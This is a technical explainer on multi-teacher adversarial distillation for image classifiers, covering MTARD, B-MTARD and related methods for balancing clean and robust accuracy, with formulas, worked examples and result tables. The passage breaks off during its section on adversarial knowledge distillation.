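# Multi-teacher distillation for balancing clean and robust accuracy

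## The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and how distillation came into it

Adversarial training is the standard way to make an image classifier resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model misclassify them. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Multi-teacher distillation is meant to recover some of that accuracy by training a new model, the student, to match the outputs of two trained models. On ordinary images the student matches a model that is accurate but not robust to attack, and on attacked images it matches one that is less accurate but more robust. The best-known schemes are MTARD (2022) and its successor B-MTARD (2023). On one view, they give the student a combination of accuracy and robustness that earlier methods could not produce. On another, a simpler method would have produced the same combination if anyone had adjusted its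 settings far enough.

A model's clean accuracy is the percentage of unmodified test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly after a specified attack has altered the images within a fixed limit.

### Attacks, and the price of resisting them

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x as a valid image within a distance ε of x that the model assigns to a different class. The most common distance for images is the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. Work on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, usually sets ε = 8/255, so an attacker may change every colour value, but none by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A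 normally trained network has no defence against such changes. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports 94.65% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy for a normally trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network.

The usual way to find such an image is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the model's loss L, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label y, changes with each pixel value. Every value then moves a small step a in the direction that raises the loss, and the attacker clips the result back into the permitted range:

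$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + a\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and Π for the clipping. Ten or twenty rounds are typical.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this attack inside the training loop. They wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

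The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the images the attack produces. With ordinary training, their wide residual network reached 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Trained against PGD, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Small networks did worse, and some collapsed into predicting one fixed class when trained against PGD, although they could learn to classify ordinary images accurately.

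A weak attack can make a model's robust accuracy look higher than it is. Croce and Hein traced two of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when a model is extremely confident, leaving the attack little gradient to use. Their AutoAttack (AA) combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size with two attacks of other kinds, one of which uses no gradients. On over 50 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten points. The difference matters for ordinary adversarial training too. The ResNet-18 that Zi and colleagues trained this way scored 51.11% under one common version of PGD and 45.83% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack figures are the ones to compare where they exist.

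### Learning from one robust teacher

Knowledge distillation began as a way to compress networks. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean proposed it in 2015: a small student network trains on the outputs of a large, finished teacher network as well as, or instead of, the correct labels. A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

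$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Here τ is the temperature. Suppose a teacher gives a photograph the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. At τ = 1 the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 1%. At τ = 5 they are 49%, 33% and 18%. The higher temperature makes the distribution much flatter but keeps the ranking the same. Such a distribution is called a soft label. Unlike the hard label "cat", it also shows that this cat looks more like a dog than like a truck.

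With S for the student and T for the teacher, the distillation loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{KD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) + \alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(S^\tau(x), T^\tau(x))$$

CE is the cross-entropy with the hard label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The factor τ² compensates for the smaller gradients caused by dividing the logits by τ, and the loss weight α sets how much the teacher counts relative to the hard label.

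*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) tested whether robustness passes from teacher to student under plain distillation, in which the student trains on clean images only. A normally trained teacher with 94.75% clean accuracy produced a student with 93.53%, but neither classified any test image correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. An adversarially trained teacher with 76.54% clean and 44.46% robust accuracy produced a student with 76.86% and 38.21%, so the student gained most of its teacher's robustness without training on attacked images. The transfer was inconsistent, however, and a larger, more robust teacher with 56.61% accuracy under PGD produced a student with only 21.69%.

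Their fix, ARD, brings the attack back in. At each step the attacker perturbs x into x′ so as to raise the student's own loss. The student then has to reproduce on x′ what the teacher outputs on the untouched x:

$$L_{\mathrm{ARD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S^\tau(x), y) + \alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(S^\tau(x'), T^\tau(x))$$

With α = 1 and the same larger teacher, a MobileNetV2 (a compact network for phones) reached 82.63% clean accuracy and 50.42% accuracy under PGD. Adversarial training without a teacher gave the same network 80.50% and 46.90%.

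ARD still uses hard labels in two places, in its clean term (whenever α is below 1) and in the attack. Zi and colleagues removed them from both. In their method, RSLAD, the robust teacher's soft labels also supervise the student on clean inputs:

$$L_{\mathrm{RSLAD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x), T(x)) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x))$$

The attacker now searches for the x′ that moves the student's output furthest from the teacher's, and the temperature stays at 1. For a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, RSLAD raised AA accuracy to 51.49%, from 49.19% with ARD and the same teacher, but clean accuracy fell from 83.93% to 83.38%. When Zi and colleagues replaced the robust teacher's soft labels in RSLAD with those of a normally trained teacher, clean accuracy rose to 85.02% and AA accuracy fell to 42.87%.

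The first term of the RSLAD loss reaches zero only when the student's distribution on a clean image equals the robust teacher's, even if the teacher misclassifies that image. This keeps clean accuracy in the low eighties, because a perfect copy of a teacher that misclassifies 15% of clean test images will misclassify the same 15%. Zi and colleagues distilled a ResNet-18 from six different robust teachers, and every student's clean accuracy was 0.8 to 2.3 points below its teacher's. A bigger teacher did not help much. The one with the highest clean accuracy, 85.64%, gave a student with 83.36%. A student can sometimes beat its teacher on clean images, as in one of Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, where an ARD student reached 79.49% and its rather weak teacher, of the same architecture, 76.54%. But a robust teacher's soft labels contain nothing that would raise a student's clean accuracy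 towards 93%. Zhao, Yu and colleagues give much the same explanation in *Enhanced Accuracy and Robustness via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, which introduced MTARD: a student guided only by a robust teacher fits that teacher's distribution and ends up with poor clean accuracy as a result.

The two CIFAR-10 teachers in the MTARD papers show how much accuracy there is to recover. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023) lists them as follows.

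| Teacher | Role | Clean accuracy | AA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | clean teacher | 93.18% | 0% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | robust teacher | 84.91% | 53.08% |

Zi and colleagues distilled RSLAD from the robust teacher, which was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and on attacked images. The 8.3-point gap in clean accuracy does not isolate the effect of robust training, because the architectures differ. The loss can be larger within one architecture. Zi and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost 11.3 points when they switched from ordinary to adversarial training. A single teacher with high clean and robust accuracy would solve the problem, but Zhao, Wang and Wei point out that the trade-off limits teachers as much as students. They therefore propose dividing the work between two teachers.

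### What it would mean to move the frontier

Write c for a model's clean accuracy and r for its robust accuracy. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one:

$$c_1 \ge c_2,\quad r_1 \ge r_2,\quad \text{with at least one strict inequality}$$

For a given architecture, training set and attack, the frontier is the set of attainable pairs (c, r) of clean and robust accuracy where neither can rise without the other falling. Researchers cannot compute the true frontier of a deep network, but they can trace one method's curve by retraining at several settings of the parameter that controls its trade-off.

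Most papers compress the pair into a single score instead. The MTARD papers use W-Robust accuracy, a weighted average that Gürel and colleagues proposed in 2021:

$$A_W = \pi_{\mathrm{nat}}\,c + \pi_{\mathrm{adv}}\,r, \qquad \pi_{\mathrm{nat}} = \pi_{\mathrm{adv}} = 0.5$$

The harmonic mean score is harsher on lopsided models:

$$H = \frac{2cr}{c+r}$$

The clean teacher in the table, which any attacker can defeat on every image, gets a W-Robust accuracy of 46.6 but a harmonic mean of 0. The robust teacher gets 69.0 and 65.3, respectively. With equal weights, W-Robust accuracy always counts a point of clean accuracy the same as a point of robust accuracy. Under the harmonic mean, a robust point is worth (c/r)² clean points, where c is clean accuracy and r is robust accuracy, which comes to about 2.6 for the robust teacher. Starting from there, a method that gives up two robust points for three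 clean ones would raise W-Robust accuracy but lower the harmonic mean.

Neither score shows whether a method has moved the frontier. A method does so only if it reaches a pair of clean and robust accuracies that the comparison method cannot match or dominate at any setting of its trade-off parameter. Three invented models illustrate this.

| Invented model | Clean | Robust | W-Robust | Harmonic mean |
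|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one teacher, usual setting | 84 | 51 | 67.5 | 63.5 |
| B: two teachers | 88 | 48 | 68.0 | 62.1 |
| C: one teacher, more weight on the clean loss | 88 | 49 | 68.5 | 62.9 |

A paper that reported only A and B could claim a higher W-Robust accuracy for B, even though neither model dominates the other and A has the higher harmonic mean. Model C dominates B, so changing the loss weight would have achieved at least as much as adding the second teacher, with less compute. If C had scored 88 and 45 instead, B would dominate C, which would be evidence in favour of the second teacher. But another setting of the single-teacher method might still match B, so showing that the second teacher helps would require a search through all the plausible settings.

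Single-teacher methods do have settings that adjust this trade-off, and small changes to them can have large effects. When Goldblum and colleagues lowered α from 1.00 to 0.95 in plain distillation from a robust teacher, clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 91.58% and robust accuracy under PGD fell from 38.21% to 9.65%. The same change had a smaller effect on ARD, whose MobileNetV2 student went from 82.63% clean and 50.42% robust accuracy to 84.70% and 46.28%. The student trained with the lower α is more accurate on both measures than a MobileNetV2 that Goldblum and colleagues trained with TRADES, which reached 83.59% and 44.79%. But TRADES has its own trade-off weight, so this comparison also covers only one setting of each method.

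*On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) reports that the trade-off in RSLAD can be adjusted in a similar way. Mixing the original hard labels back in raises the student's accuracy, while giving more weight to the teacher's labels raises its robustness, and the better compromises lie near an equal mix. Zi and colleagues also varied RSLAD's own α, but they plotted only robust accuracy, so their plot doesn't show the trade-off with clean accuracy. Robust accuracy under PGD rose until the clean and adversarial terms had equal weight, then stayed near 55.9%.

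The choice of which training snapshot to keep can also shift a model's balance between clean and robust accuracy. For RSLAD, Zi and colleagues kept the snapshot with the best robust accuracy under PGD. Zhao and colleagues retrained RSLAD for B-MTARD's comparisons and kept the snapshot with the best W-Robust accuracy. Their ResNet-18 student reached 83.99% clean accuracy and 50.98% AA accuracy, 0.6 points higher and 0.5 points lower, respectively, than Zi and colleagues' result. These were separate training runs, so some of the difference may be chance. A half-point difference between two papers' tables is therefore weak evidence that the trade-off has changed.

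## How MTARD and B-MTARD train a student from two teachers

### One training step

MTARD keeps the adversarial training loop, but the student learns from the soft labels of two trained teachers with fixed weights. In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, each step uses a batch of 128 training images and runs as follows.

1. PGD attacks the student from a slightly randomised start, with ten steps of 2/255 that raise its cross-entropy with the true label, within the usual limit of 8/255.
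2. The clean teacher classifies the original images, and the robust teacher classifies the attacked ones.
3. The student classifies both sets. One KL divergence measures how far its outputs on the originals are from the clean teacher's, and another how far its outputs on the attacked images are from the robust teacher's.
4. The algorithm updates the two loss weights. One step of gradient descent then changes the student so as to lower the weighted sum of the losses.

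In symbols, with y for the true label and T_nat and T_adv for the clean and the robust teacher:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}(S(x_{\mathrm{nat}}+\delta), y)$$

$$L_{\mathrm{nat}} = \mathrm{KL}(S(x_{\mathrm{nat}}), T_{\mathrm{nat}}(x_{\mathrm{nat}})), \qquad L_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathrm{KL}(S(x_{\mathrm{adv}}), T_{\mathrm{adv}}(x_{\mathrm{adv}}))$$

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = w_{\mathrm{nat}}L_{\mathrm{nat}} + w_{\mathrm{adv}}L_{\mathrm{adv}}, \qquad w_{\mathrm{nat}} + w_{\mathrm{adv}} = 1$$

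Zi and colleagues trained RSLAD with the same batch size, number of attack steps and learning-rate schedule over 300 passes through the data, so RSLAD and MTARD differ mainly in their losses. RSLAD's attack pushes the student's output away from the robust teacher's soft label, whereas MTARD's pushes it away from the correct class, which is the only use of the true label in MTARD.

MTARD also changes the robust teacher's input from the clean photograph to the attacked one. In ARD and RSLAD, the student is trained to reproduce the robust teacher's output for the clean photograph when given the attacked version. Suppose the robust teacher gives a photograph of a cat 80% for "cat" before the attack and 55% after it, while the clean teacher gives 99% before the attack. RSLAD's target would be 80% for both versions, which a student can match by giving the same output for both. MTARD's targets would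 be 99% for the clean version and 55% for the attacked one. To match them exactly, the student's confidence would have to fall by 44 percentage points over a change of at most 8/255 in each colour value. The more the teachers differ in confidence, the harder it is for one smooth function to fit both.

PGD builds the attacked images against the student, so they are probably easier for the robust teacher to classify than images built against the teacher itself. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect in the opposite direction. MTARD's ResNet-18 student classified 65.17% of images correctly when a 20-step PGD attack targeted the robust teacher, and 53.60% when it targeted the student.

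The second teacher adds little computation to each training step. The attack alone needs ten forward and ten backward passes through the student, while the clean teacher needs only one forward pass. The clean teacher must be trained first, but ordinary training takes much less computation than adversarial training.

### How MTARD sets the loss weights

The simplest version of the method fixes both weights in advance. Zhao and colleagues argue that this can let one teacher dominate, so that the student learns hardly anything from the other or even forgets what it had learnt. Their remedy is to recalculate the weights at every step, according to how far each loss has fallen since training began. They call the ratio the relative loss:

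$$\tilde L_i(t) = \frac{L_i(t)}{L_i(0)}$$

L_i(0) is the loss on the very first batch. A relative loss of 0.2 means that four fifths of the initial loss has gone. The weight on the adversarial loss then moves a little towards that loss's share of the total:

$$w_{\mathrm{adv}}(t) = r_w\,\frac{\tilde L_{\mathrm{adv}}(t)^\beta}{\tilde L_{\mathrm{nat}}(t)^\beta + \tilde L_{\mathrm{adv}}(t)^\beta} + (1-r_w)\,w_{\mathrm{adv}}(t-1)$$

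The clean loss gets the remaining weight. Zhao and colleagues set the rate r_w to 0.025 and the exponent β to 1.

Take relative losses of 0.2 for the clean loss and 0.5 for the adversarial loss, and suppose that both weights are 0.500. The student has made less progress on attacked images, so the target for the adversarial weight is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.714. One step takes the weight to

$$0.025 \times 0.714 + 0.975 \times 0.500 = 0.505$$

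and leaves 0.495 for the clean loss. If the relative losses stayed where they were, the adversarial weight would reach about 0.697 after 100 steps. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 391 steps, so the moving average smooths out the noise between batches but delays the weight by only a fraction of a pass.

The exponent β matters more. Setting β = 0 always gives a target of 0.5, while β = 2 gives 0.862 with the same relative losses. A larger β puts more weight on whichever loss has fallen less.

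The relative loss comes from work on networks that learn several tasks at once. Zhao and colleagues cite a paper on evaluating defences against adversarial examples as its source, apparently by mistake. The formula and the rate of 0.025 match those in *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2018), which trained one network to predict, for instance, depth, object classes and surface directions from the same indoor photograph. GradNorm, however, balances gradient sizes. It measures the gradient that each weighted loss produces in the shared part of the network, then adjusts the weights until the gradients reach their target sizes, which are larger for tasks with higher relative losses.

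Unlike GradNorm, MTARD computes the weights from the relative losses alone, without measuring gradients. If both losses have fallen by the same fraction but the clean loss produces gradients three times as large, GradNorm would settle on weights of 0.25 for the clean loss and 0.75 for the adversarial loss, which makes the weighted gradients equal in size. MTARD would settle on 0.5 each, so the clean loss would still have three times as much influence on the student.

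Nor does the rule force the relative losses to become equal. Ignore the smoothing, so that each weight equals its target. With β = 1, the combined gradient is then proportional to

$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{nat}}}{L_{\mathrm{nat}}(0)}\nabla L_{\mathrm{nat}} + \frac{L_{\mathrm{adv}}}{L_{\mathrm{adv}}(0)}\nabla L_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac{1}{2}\nabla\left(\frac{L_{\mathrm{nat}}^2}{L_{\mathrm{nat}}(0)} + \frac{L_{\mathrm{adv}}^2}{L_{\mathrm{adv}}(0)}\right)$$

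So the student moves in the direction that lowers the sum of the two squared losses, each divided by that loss's initial value. Squaring gives a large loss more weight, which pulls the relative losses together, but they can still differ when the sum is at its lowest. If imitating the robust teacher under attack is much harder for a small network than imitating the clean teacher on ordinary images, training may end with relative losses of 0.2 for the clean teacher and 0.5 for the robust teacher, and an adversarial weight of 0.714.

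Zhao and colleagues present the rule as a way to avoid tuning the loss weights by hand, but *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024) lists MTARD's balancing weights among the settings that need tuning. The rule sets w_adv automatically, but someone still has to choose β, which affects the value w_adv reaches. The denominators also depend on a single batch of 128 images at the start of roughly 117,000 steps. This seems to matter little, since a 10% higher initial adversarial loss in the example would have lowered the target weight only from 0.714 to 0.694. Chen and colleagues recommend using a theoretical initial loss when the measured one varies a lot between initialisations.

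### How B-MTARD sets the temperatures

B-MTARD keeps MTARD's two losses and weight rule but changes the soft labels. In *Mitigating the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023), which first presented the method, Zhao, Wang and Wei noticed that the clean teacher's outputs were far more confident than the robust teacher's. They measured this with a quantity they call the knowledge scale.

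The starting point is a network that knows nothing and gives each of C classes the probability 1/C. A teacher's knowledge scale K is the KL divergence between its output p and this uniform prediction:

$$K = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{1/C} = \log C - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one class has all the probability and log C when every class has the same amount. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and log 10 is 2.303, so K ranges from 0 when the prediction is uniform to 2.303 when one class has all the probability.

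Zhao, Wang and Wei report K for both CIFAR-10 teachers before and after balancing. The entropies in the table follow by subtraction. The last column gives the number of equally likely classes that would have the same entropy.

| Teacher | K | H = 2.303 − K | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, before balancing | 2.2518 | 0.051 | 1.05 |
| Robust, before balancing | 1.3379 | 0.965 | 2.6 |
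| Clean, after balancing | 1.2480 | 1.055 | 2.9 |
| Robust, after balancing | 1.3249 | 0.978 | 2.7 |

Before balancing, the clean teacher's soft labels are close to hard ones. A teacher that puts 99.4% on one class and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine has an entropy of about 0.051. When that class is correct, MTARD's clean loss is almost the same as the hard-label cross-entropy in ARD, even though Zhao and colleagues had called hard labels a less than ideal way to raise clean accuracy. The average may hide a minority of images on which the clean teacher is much less sure, but at a temperature of 1, its labels for most images cannot convey much about which classes resemble each other.

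Zhao, Wang and Wei prove that entropy rises with temperature, and the slope has a simple form:

$$\frac{dH}{d\tau} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(z)}{\tau^3}$$

The numerator is the variance of the logits z, weighted by the softened probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, so entropy never falls as the temperature rises, and it stays constant only if all the logits are equal. In the earlier example, with logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, entropy rises from 0.40 at τ = 1 to 1.02 at τ = 5. The maximum for three classes is log 3, or about 1.10.

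B-MTARD uses this to bring the teachers' entropies together. Both temperatures start at 1, and each step moves them by a fixed amount of 0.001:

$$\tau_{\mathrm{nat}} \leftarrow \tau_{\mathrm{nat}} - 0.001\,\mathrm{sign}(H_{\mathrm{nat}} - H_{\mathrm{adv}})$$

$$\tau_{\mathrm{adv}} \leftarrow \tau_{\mathrm{adv}} - 0.001\,\mathrm{sign}(H_{\mathrm{adv}} - H_{\mathrm{nat}})$$

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, so the size of the entropy gap does not affect the step size. Clipping keeps both temperatures between 1 and 10.

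At the start, H_nat is about 0.051 and H_adv is about 0.965. The first difference is negative, so the clean teacher's temperature rises to 1.001. The robust teacher's temperature would fall to 0.999, but it stays at the lower bound of 1. Only the clean teacher's temperature can change until its entropy exceeds the robust teacher's. For the invented teacher with 99.4% on one class, an entropy of 1.055 would require a temperature of about 2.15, which lowers its top probability to 77%. The temperature would reach that value in 1,150 steps, or about three of the 300 passes through the data.

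Many pairs of temperatures would give the teachers equal entropy. Both teachers' predictions could be close to uniform, or, if the robust teacher's temperature were allowed to fall well below 1, both could be nearly as confident as the clean teacher's are at first. The starting values and the lower bound lead to a pair that leaves the robust teacher almost unchanged. This fits the reported figures, in which balancing lowered the clean teacher's K by about 1.00 and the robust teacher's by 0.013. In practice, B-MTARD makes the clean teacher's predictions on clean images about as uncertain as the robust teacher's already are on attacked ones.

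The student's temperature stays at 1. The standard distillation loss instead divides both the student's and the teacher's logits by the same τ, so a student can match a softened label and still be confident when τ returns to 1. In B-MTARD, the clean loss reaches zero only if the student's ordinary output is as flat as the softened label. In the cat example, softening might lower the clean target from 99% to 77%, much nearer to the 55% that the robust teacher gives on the attacked image. The student can then fit both targets with a smaller change in its output between the clean and attacked images. This may be a better argument for softening the clean teacher than the idea that both teachers should supply equal amounts of knowledge.

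### Checking the knowledge-scale derivation

The formula K = log C − H is right for the divergence that Zhao, Wang and Wei compute in their proof, which is that of the teacher's output from the uniform prediction. Their definition has the two distributions in the opposite order. KL divergence is not symmetric, and in the usual mathematical notation the order in the definition would give

$$\sum_k \frac{1}{C}\log\frac{1/C}{p_k} = -\log C - \frac{1}{C}\sum_k \log p_k$$

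The definition's version has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the teacher's probability for any class approaches zero. For a ten-class teacher with 99.91% on one class and 0.01% on each of the others, the definition's version gives 5.99, while the proof's version gives 2.29, just below its upper limit of 2.303. For a milder teacher, with 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others, they give 1.85 and 1.80. The two versions differ most for very confident outputs, which the clean teacher produces.

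The mismatch between the definition and the proof may come from a convention in PyTorch, the software library used for much of this research. Its KL function takes the model's output first and the target second, but weights the log-ratio by the target's probabilities. If the definition follows this convention, it agrees with the proof. The convention would also explain why the MTARD losses put the student first. The algorithm is unaffected either way, because the temperature update compares entropies directly and doesn't compute a divergence from the uniform prediction.

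With the target's probabilities in front, K has another meaning that links the two balancing rules. An untrained student's output is often close to uniform, and the loss of an exactly uniform student is

$$\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{1/C} = K$$

The knowledge scale is therefore the loss that the student would start with. For the CIFAR-10 teachers at τ = 1, the clean loss would start at about 2.25 and the adversarial loss at about 1.34. Chen and colleagues suggest log C as the theoretical starting value for a cross-entropy loss with hard labels, and K is the same quantity for soft labels. By dividing by L(0), MTARD thus already corrects for the clean teacher's larger scale when it sets the weights. B-MTARD's temperatures also change the labels that the student tries to match.

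The two rules can also interfere with each other, because changing a teacher's temperature can shift the loss weights. If B-MTARD takes its reference losses from the first batch, as MTARD does, it records them while both temperatures are still 1. Softening the clean teacher then lowers the clean loss even if the student learns nothing. For a student whose output stayed uniform, the relative clean loss would fall to 1.2480/2.2518 = 0.55, while the relative adversarial loss would fall only to 1.3249/1.3379 = 0.99. The weight rule would then move the adversarial weight towards 0.64, as if the student had progressed faster on clean images. A real student learns at the same time, so the size of the effect in practice is hard to predict.

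Anyone reimplementing B-MTARD also needs to check which entropies the update compares. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, a comparison published in July 2026, restates the rule in an appendix with the student's entropy in place of the robust teacher's. This may be only a misprint. If the code did the same, the clean teacher's temperature would depend on the student's confidence during training, rising while the student's predictions were uncertain and falling again if they became more confident than the softened teacher's.

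### Confidence, correctness and accuracy

The "knowledge scale" K measures a teacher's confidence. It depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which class each belongs to, so a teacher that gives a photograph of a dog 99.4% for "dog" has the same K as one that gives it 99.4% for "cat". Raising the clean teacher's temperature lowers its K from 2.25 to 1.25 but doesn't change its predictions, so its clean accuracy stays the same.

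Whether a teacher's confidence helps can depend on the image. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) studied students with one robust teacher and identified a consistent subset of the training images that a given student cannot learn to classify robustly. In their theoretical model, confident labels on those images make the student memorise noise, which eventually overwhelms what it has learnt from the other images, a result they call robust overfitting. A teacher that is unsure about the same images suppresses this memorisation, and they found that the teacher's entropy on the subset strongly indicated how robust the student would become.

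B-MTARD uses one temperature per teacher for all images, easy or hard. Two teachers could have the same average entropy even if one makes uncertain predictions only on the images the student cannot learn and the other makes slightly uncertain predictions on every image. The temperature rule would treat them the same, though Lee and Chung's results suggest that the first would make a better robust teacher. Their work doesn't show what the entropy of a clean teacher should be, since they analysed supervision only from robust teachers.

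The temperature rule equalises the average uncertainty of the two teachers' labels, and the weight rule pushes the student towards equal fractional progress on the two losses. Neither rule targets clean or robust accuracy, and a lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. Suppose the robust teacher gives an attacked photograph of a dog 40% for "dog", 38% for "cat" and 22% for "truck". A student that outputs 80%, 15% and 5% classifies the photograph correctly but has a KL loss of 0.40. Training would favour a student that outputs 38%, 40% and 22%, which has a loss of only 0.001 but misclassifies the dog as a cat.

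Such near-ties are more likely when the labels are flat, as the robust teacher's often are. Over a whole dataset, a student that closely imitates an accurate teacher will usually be accurate too, which is why distillation works. But equal progress on the losses does not guarantee any particular balance between the accuracies. Zhao and colleagues list attention to W-Robust accuracy as one of MTARD's advantages, yet neither the losses nor the weight rule includes that score. They use it only to choose which snapshot of the trained student to keep.

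## Other ways to combine an accurate model with a robust one in training

In MTARD, the accurate model supplies targets only for unmodified images. Researchers have also used a normally trained model to set the targets for attacked images, to label extra training examples, and to mark answers that the student should avoid. Several of the resulting students beat their baselines on both clean and robust accuracy, but those baselines were usually models trained without a teacher or with another two-teacher method. Compared with a student trained by one robust teacher, most of these students had higher clean accuracy but lower robustness.

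### Clean logits as targets for attacked images

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, did without a robust teacher altogether. In the simpler of their two methods, BGAT, a normally trained model N is finished and fixed. The robust model R has to reproduce, on the attacked image x′, the logits that N gives the original image x:

$$L_{\mathrm{BGAT}} = \mathrm{MSE}(R(x'), N(x))$$

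MSE is the mean squared error. The loss has no term for R's output on the clean image x. Cui and colleagues argue that it needs none because x lies inside the range the attacker searches, so if R is right at the worst point the attack can find, it should also be right at x. BGAT therefore avoids MTARD's conflict between a confident target for the clean image and a less confident one for the attacked version. But R may be unable to match the single target, because a normally trained model makes near-certain predictions for most images, and a robust model can rarely do that over a whole neighbourhood.

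The second method, LBGAT, lets the target adapt. Both networks start from random weights and train together:

$$L_{\mathrm{LBGAT}} = \mathrm{MSE}(R(x'), N(x)) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(N(x), y), \qquad \beta = 1$$

The first term changes both networks, pulling N and R towards each other. The cross-entropy keeps N accurate on clean images but still lets it move away from logits that R cannot match. N was only a ResNet-18, while R was a WideResNet-34-10, the architecture of MTARD's robust teacher.

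Cui and colleagues compared LBGAT with TRADES at two settings of α, the weight on the TRADES penalty. They also tried adding this penalty to LBGAT. The perturbation limit in these tests was 0.031, almost exactly 8/255.

| WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, α = 1 | 88.64 | 48.11 | 62.37 | 22.24 |
| TRADES, α = 6 | 84.92 | 52.64 | 56.50 | 26.87 |
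| LBGAT, α = 0 | 88.22 | 52.86 | 70.03 | 27.05 |
| LBGAT, α = 6 | 81.98 | 53.14 | 60.43 | 29.34 |

On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, LBGAT without the penalty dominates both TRADES models. On CIFAR-10 it dominates TRADES at α = 6, but by only 0.22 points of AA accuracy, or 22 of the 10,000 test images. Compared with TRADES at α = 1, it loses 0.42 clean points and gains 4.75 robust points. A straight line between the two TRADES results passes through about 48.6% AA accuracy at LBGAT's clean accuracy, which puts LBGAT about four points above the line. Two settings are too few to show the shape of the real TRADES curve, which may well rise above the line, but it would have to rise about four points to reach LBGAT. With the penalty at α = 6, LBGAT still dominates TRADES at the same α on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it loses 2.94 clean points and gains only half a robust point.

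This is good evidence that an accurate model can help even without a robust teacher. It is also relevant to MTARD's choice of teacher. An LBGAT model with the same architecture as MTARD's robust teacher came within about 0.2 points of that teacher's AA accuracy and had over three points more clean accuracy, before any distillation into a smaller student.

It is less clear which part of LBGAT produces the improvement. On CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under a 20-step PGD attack, ordinary adversarial training scored 86.82% clean and 52.87% robust. BGAT, which uses a fixed guide model, scored 89.00% and 55.40%, and LBGAT, whose guide adapts during training, scored 87.08% and 56.60%. But BGAT's guide was an ensemble of two large networks, so the two guides differed in size as well as in whether they adapted. The LBGAT variant with α = 0 has the same loss as plain LBGAT but scored higher,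 at 88.22% and 57.55%, perhaps because its training attack follows TRADES.

In the ablations, adding a hard-label loss for R raised clean accuracy by 0.13 points and lowered PGD accuracy by 2.05. Replacing the squared error with the KL divergence, which MTARD uses, lowered clean accuracy by 0.22 points and robust accuracy by 1.45. When N and R shared their convolution weights on CIFAR-100 and kept only their normalisation layers separate, clean accuracy fell from 70.03% to 64.89% and AA accuracy from 27.05% to 24.02%, so the accurate model apparently needs to be a separate network.

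BGAT's gain in robustness was measured with PGD. When Zi and colleagues used soft labels from a fixed, normally trained teacher in RSLAD, the student's AutoAttack accuracy was about three points lower than with their ordinary adversarial training on hard labels. So the gains under AutoAttack may depend on letting the accurate model adapt.

### Mixing the teacher's output with the true label

Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard found another way to limit the damage from a non-robust teacher. Their method in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, adversarial knowledge distillation (AKD), blends the teacher's output on the attacked image with the hard label and trains the student on the blend:

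$$L_{\mathrm{AKD}} = \mathrm{CE}(S(x'),\; \alpha T(x') + (1-\alpha)y)$$

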